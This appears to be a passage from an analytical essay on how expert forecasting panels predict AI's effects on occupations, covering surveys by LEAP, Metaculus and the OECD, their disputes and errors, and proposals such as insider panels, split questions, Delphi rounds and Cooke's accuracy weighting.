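The recruiters were judging a machine that did part of their job without them, whereas the developers were judging a tool they controlled. Pride could explain why the recruiters expected too little of the AI and the developers too much. But the recruiters may also have had less experience with voice agents than the developers had with chatbots, which nearly all the developers had used before the trial. Asking people who know voice AI but have never interviewed anyone to forecast the same trial would help separate these explanations.

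Some outsiders forecast experiments well. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans that economists had filed before running their studies and asked them to forecast 3,068 results from 39 papers, all released after the models' training data ended. The models made small errors and gave wider ranges for the results that proved harder to predict. However, Vivalt suspects that much economic research only modestly changes what people already believed, which would make its results easier to forecast. The slowdown in METR's trial surprised nearly everybody, so a harder test would be to give the experts' briefing to a model that had never read about the trial and see whether it forecast a slowdown.

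## Forecasting panels and how they could correct for ignorance of a job

In METR's trial, several groups forecast one result. Standing panels ask similar people many questions and publish the answers for governments, colleges and employers to use in planning. The organisers choose who sits on a panel and how to word its questions, so they could make up for some of what forecasters don't know about a job. The main panels have done little of this so far.

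### Who forecasts, and what they forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute has run its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. It has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 specialists in AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Many of its questions concern work. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024, compared with a median of 10 per cent among the public. Experts expected driverless cars to provide 20 per cent of ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, compared with 12 per cent for the public.

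Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. An expert's profession made little difference. Of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, 32 showed a statistically significant gap, when chance alone would produce about 20.

The institute also worked with economists on a one-off study that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of the American economy in 2030 and 2050 by 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They gave forecasts for the world they expected and for scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The scenarios described what AI could do by 2030, not how widely people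 used it. The survey took about eight hours, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a hub on American jobs that anyone can join. Five professional forecasters also take part and must explain their reasoning. According to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, these professionals need a record of at least 75 scored questions. The questions are about displacement because their answers will come from the government's annual count of workers in each occupation.

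None of the organisers recruits people because they have done the jobs in question. The members of the public must include some nurses and drivers, but the published results do not separate them from everyone else.

### Where the groups differ on jobs

Karger and colleagues showed each participant ten of 43 broad occupational groups and asked them to rank the ten by how employment would change between 2025 and 2030. The economists were most likely to expect growth for personal service workers, carers, health professionals and the armed forces. They were least likely to expect it for clerks, machine operators and assemblers. Asking them to assume rapid AI progress barely changed the order. Only about 16 economists judged each group, so small differences between groups mean little.

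The economists' forecasts had no visible relationship with the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. This is not necessarily an error, because the scores do not account for demand for workers. For example, an economist may expect more health workers because the population is ageing.

The four sets of forecasters disagreed more about broad kinds of work. The table gives their median forecasts for 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, as shares of the labour force.

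| | White-collar | Blue-collar | Care and service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share, 2025 | 20.4% | 12.7% | 46.3% |
| Economists | 20.0% | 8.0% | 57.1% |
| AI experts | 18.0% | 9.0% | 49.8% |
| Superforecasters | 16.0% | 9.1% | 52.0% |
| Public | 22.0% | 9.5% | 42.0% |

The public was the only group to expect care and service work to shrink. Some of its members do that work, while presumably few of the economists have done it for long. But the public may instead have taken the rapid scenario's robots, which can help in any home, more seriously. Looking at care workers' answers separately would help to settle whether experience of the work explains the difference.

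Karger and colleagues also worked out what the economists disagreed about. For labour force participation in 2050, differences over how a given level of AI would affect the economy made up 39.7 per cent of the total variation, while differences over how far AI would progress made up 0.2 per cent. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. The calculation may overstate the contrast, because two economists who both imagine "rapid" progress may imagine different machines. Even so, the disagreement is mainly about adoption and displacement, where knowledge of particular jobs could be useful. When LEAP members answered the scenario question in February 2026, they thought rapid progress more likely than the study's participants had, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

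Metaculus's forecasters depart from the exposure indices on teachers and warehouse workers. Teachers score high on exposure, but the forecasters expect only a mild decline because parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. Warehouse workers score low, but the forecasters expect robots to replace more of them by 2035. Nearly everyone has spent years in a classroom, so the forecast for teachers draws on something like first-hand knowledge, though from the pupil's side, while the forecast for warehouse workers depends on progress in robotics.

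Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which covers the first round, lists teachers among the occupations expected to grow, so that forecast has since changed direction. Forecasters in that round also expected the three most vulnerable categories, which included software developers, to shrink by 17.2 per cent by 2035 and the three least vulnerable to grow by 4.6 per cent. Metaculus picks these categories by their forecasts, so the figures are not independent findings about vulnerability.

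### A forecast that came true five years early

Few of these forecasts can be scored yet, and the clearest result so far concerns programming. In late 2025 LEAP members forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent.

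The forecast for 2026 was therefore at least 19 points too low. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. Each problem is worth nearly seven points, so the experts missed by about three problems. Still, the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, and forecasts about mathematics did too.

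Ignorance of the job is a poor explanation here, because many panel members write programs. The benchmark forecast was also about technical feasibility alone. The same members expected beginners to make up about 7 per cent of new recruits at the largest technology companies in 2026, and about the same share in 2040. That forecast depends on what employers do, and it could prove accurate even though the benchmark forecast did not.

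The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to repeat its questions, as its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes. Comparing the answers gives a minimum size for the errors before any outcome is known, as it did for the three surveys of AI researchers.

### The dispute over the scenario question

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for reality. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. No option described little or no progress, so the choices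 might have led panelists to forecast more progress than they otherwise would have.

The other objection was that the institute had reported a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, when members had forecast its share of the panel's votes, not its probability. As Bouchard pointed out, someone 51 per cent sure that 30 per cent of the panel would choose "slow" and someone 99 per cent sure of it would both answer 30.

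Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that a scenario could be the best match even if reality turned out slower, and that some members thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Murphy agreed that the report should have used the words "best matching". After further criticism the institute also rewrote the result to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, but it did not change the scenarios.

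The first objection is now partly out of date. Judging by METR's measurements of task length, the programming part of the slow scenario had nearly come true by early 2026, almost five years early. Bouchard's doubts about household robots look sounder. This uneven progress makes the scenarios awkward for forecasting jobs, because each one bundles programming with household robots, while a programmer's prospects depend on the first and a cleaner's on the second.

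### Computer scientists and the hairdressing exam

In 2016 the OECD had experts rate AI on tests of adult literacy and numeracy, which any computer scientist can understand. For a later project it used occupational tests, which Staneva says came from German vocational examinations and American licensing tests. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes how 12 computer scientists judged work they did not know.

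In July 2022 the 12 panel members rated 13 tasks from six occupations, including manicures, nursing and metalwork, on a scale from 0 per cent (AI cannot do it) to 100 per cent (AI can). At least seven members leaned the same way on nine tasks, but each member's average across all the tasks ranged from 30 to 73 per cent. Some admitted that they knew too little about metalwork and cosmetology to match the work to what robots can do, and the robotics specialists had the same trouble. Some looked up nursing and cosmetic procedures online. One task was to build a 3D computer model of a part, but the description did not specify whether the part was a cup or a car.

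Most tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than those with long ones. The raters were 35 per cent confident that a machine could give a manicure, which the test described briefly, and 19 per cent confident that one could perm a client's hair, which the test described at length. Domain blindness predicts this, because readers do not notice the awkward parts that a short description leaves out. But a manicure may also be easier, as Kalamova acknowledges. A fairer test would have two groups rate the same task, one from a long description and the other from a short one.

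In September the OECD showed the experts videos and better job analyses, and asked them to rate the abilities each task required instead of the whole task. The experts found the scales confusing, partly because the definitions of the abilities overlapped. They had liked that the first survey divided each task into steps, and some had suggested bringing in job analysts and specialists from the trades. The study shows that the experts felt they knew too little about the jobs, but it does not show how much this distorted their ratings, because no hairdresser or metalworker rated the tasks.

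Better knowledge of the trades would not have made all the results accurate. ChatGPT appeared two months after the second survey, and the experts later said it could do some of the language tasks they had rated as moderately hard. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD has since switched to comparing measured AI abilities with what occupations require, and by this measure office and administrative work comes closest to what AI can do.

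### Seats for insiders and a divided question

The obvious correction is to put people who do each job on the panel. Paying ten insiders from each of the 43 occupational groups what Karger and colleagues paid for eight hours would cost $344,000. A one-hour survey about only their own job would cost $43,000. Recruiting them may be harder than paying them. About 3 per cent of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and at that rate, recruiting 430 insiders would take about 14,000 invitations.

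There is only modest evidence that including insiders on forecasting panels would correct for ignorance of a job. The developers in METR's study came 15 points closer to the measured result than the economists did, but they answered a differently worded question. Insiders also have no special knowledge of AI, so relying on them for the whole forecast would replace ignorance of the job with ignorance of AI. It makes more sense to ask each group about the part it knows.

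Suppose, to invent an example, that a panel has to forecast whether most hospitals in a country will let software check prescriptions with no pharmacist involved by the end of 2032. AI experts put the chance that software will be accurate enough at 0.8. Hospital pharmacists put the chance that most hospitals would then rely on it at 0.3, because the law requires a pharmacist's signature and many checks involve ringing the doctor. Hospitals will not rely on software that doesn't work, so

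*P*(adopted) = *P*(feasible) × *P*(adopted, if feasible) = 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

The AI experts had guessed 0.6 when asked the whole question at once. Dividing that by their 0.8 estimate for the software implies they assumed a 0.75 chance of adoption. The two groups may agree entirely about the software but disagree about whether hospitals will adopt it, so the panel knows which point to investigate.

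Splitting the question can introduce errors. Pharmacists who doubt the software may give a lower estimate of adoption for that reason, and multiplying the two estimates then counts their doubt twice. Each extra step also lowers the answer. Five steps with a 0.9 chance each give 0.59, which is too low if hospitals that manage one step usually manage the next. Pharmacists may not be the best judges of adoption either, since managers buy the software and governments write the rules. A panel might do better to include pharmacists, managers and government officials.

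The method also fails if the insiders are defensive, as the German tax advisers may have been when they rated their own work. Suppose the AI experts are right about feasibility and the pharmacists say 0.3 whatever they privately believe. The table shows how far each forecast would miss if the pharmacists' private belief were correct.

| Pharmacists' private belief | Correct forecast | Miss by the divided question (0.24) | Miss by the single guess (0.6) |
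|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

If the pharmacists privately believe 0.7, the correction makes the forecast eight times worse than the guess it replaced. The corrected forecast and the original guess are equally wrong when the private belief is 0.525, so the correction can still help if panelists are somewhat defensive, but not if they are very defensive.

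It is safer to ask insiders for facts than for forecasts. A pharmacist can say how many prescriptions a day need a phone call and which rule requires a pharmacist's signature. Other people can check those answers, and someone with less at stake can use them to estimate the probability of automation. This method misses whatever the pharmacist knows but cannot put into words.

### Rounds of exchange

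Forecasters can also learn about the job from one another. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, members answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. Anonymity makes it easier for members to change their minds and reduces the influence of famous members. An AI expert who had pictured a pharmacist comparing two lists could read about the pharmacist's phone calls and lower the estimate. The OECD's raters met to discuss their ratings, but none of them had done the jobs, so they could not give one another the missing knowledge.

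In an early Delphi trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the last from 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether the answers had also become more accurate. Gene Rowe and George Wright's review of later experiments (1999) is more reassuring. Delphi groups were more accurate than the simple average of separate forecasts in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two.

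Those experiments mostly used groups whose members knew similar things. On a panel with nine AI experts and one pharmacist, the median reflects the AI experts' opinion, and a pharmacist who sees it may change their answer to match. Organisers could prevent that by reporting each group's answers separately. They would also need to pay people for several rounds and keep them from dropping out. LEAP already has much of the material, since members wrote 1.7 million words explaining their answers in the first three surveys.

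### Weighting people by tested accuracy

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, devised a way to decide whom to listen to. Each expert answers test questions whose answers the organiser knows and the expert does not. For each one, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, so that the truth should fall below the low value 5 per cent of the time, between the low and middle values 45 per cent, between the middle and high values 45 per cent, and above the high value 5 per cent. The organiser counts where the truth actually fell and calculates

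calibration = *P*(χ² > 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*))

Here *N* is the number of test questions, *s* is the share of true answers that fell in a range, *p* is the share that should have, and the sum runs over the four ranges. χ² is a standard statistical quantity (with three degrees of freedom) that measures how far counts stray by chance. The result is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly. The expert's weight is then

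weight = calibration × information, or 0 if calibration is below a cut-off

where information is higher for experts who give narrower ranges.

Two pharmacists might each answer 20 questions about past automation, such as what share of hospital prescriptions a machine packed in 2020. If a pharmacist is well calibrated, the truth should fall in the four ranges about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. The first pharmacist's counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1, which gives a calibration of 0.83. The second understates automation, so the truth lies above the highest value eight times. The counts are 0, 4, 8 and 8, which gives a calibration of about 0.00002, and the second pharmacist's forecasts get no weight. The method can therefore catch some defensive insiders, provided that people who understate past automation also understate future automation.

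Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the weights on 33 studies by setting them with some of the test questions and judging them on the rest. On a combined measure of calibration and information, the weighted forecasts beat equal weighting in 26 studies. They scored higher because their ranges were narrower, although equal weighting was better calibrated.

Writing the test questions is the hard part. A panel on 43 occupational groups would need perhaps ten good questions for each, with answers that an insider could estimate but would not know. The questions also need to test knowledge of the occupation, since a test on programming benchmarks would favour people who follow AI without measuring their grasp of nursing. Some insiders who know a job well would fail because they have never expressed a belief as a range, so the organisers would have to train them first or lose the people they were trying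 to include.

### Knowing a trade without practising it

The sociologist Harry Collins has argued that people can learn to talk about a skilled field like its practitioners without being able to do the work. Collins calls this interactional expertise, and people acquire it through long conversation with practitioners. In 2006, after decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves, Collins and a physicist from the field answered the same technical questions. Nine researchers in the field then tried to identify the physicist's answers. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins.

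Such people could bring a forecasting panel much of what insiders know without having their own pay or pride at stake. Candidates might include job analysts, trade journalists and sociologists who study work. Their record is mixed. Viscelli, who had also driven a truck, did better than earlier forecasters of trucking, and Gans and two other economists did better than Hinton on radiology. But the trade journalist who expected trucks to keep an attentive driver misjudged what developers were building.

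Collins's test measured how well people could talk about physics, but forecasting which tasks will be hard for a machine may depend on things practitioners seldom mention, such as the feel of a worn tool. Panelists also can't spend decades immersed in every occupation, and a few weeks of site visits might produce the overconfidence that MacKenzie's certainty trough suggests. Before relying on candidates, a panel could check their understanding with a version of Collins's test, using nurses or machinists as the judges.

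### Keeping score by occupation

All these corrections require a record of which forecasters were wrong about which jobs, and in which direction. A panel could build this record by running the ideal test proposed at the start and measuring signed errors separately for feasibility, adoption and displacement.

The 2026 study nearly produced such a record unintentionally. If its 401 members of the public were spread evenly over the 43 occupational groups, about 93 of their 4,010 rankings would concern their own group. If they had forecast percentages instead, and errors typically varied by 20 points, that would be enough to detect an accuracy advantage of about four points on their own jobs. The actual number of own-group rankings is lower because some of them have no job, and the groups are broad, so "health professional" describes a nurse only loosely. But recording occupations would take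 almost no effort, and LEAP has more than three times as many members of the public.

A panel can score its forecasts against employment counts or tests of what AI can do. Metaculus will be able to score its 2027 employment questions first, but employment depends on recessions as well as automation, and the government statisticians who produce the counts advise caution in using them to measure trends. Tests of AI give results sooner. The College Fix's *Far from human-level* reports that Berkeley researchers have built one with more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, all supplied by experts, and that every system they tried, including Claude Fable 5, scored zero on the hardest tier. Panel members, both insiders and outsiders, could forecast AI's score in each occupation a year ahead.

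Correcting new forecasts by old errors is riskier. The economists' forecast of a 39 per cent time saving missed the result of METR's first trial by 58 points. Subtracting those 58 points from the same forecast a few months later would have produced a forecast of another slowdown, which would have missed the second trial's estimate for the returning developers by 37 points. The uncorrected forecast would have missed it by 21. Errors about a job should last longer than errors about AI. Prescriptions, for example, will probably still need phone calls next year. A panel that scores the two kinds of error separately could keep its corrections for adoption from year to year and estimate what AI can do afresh each time.
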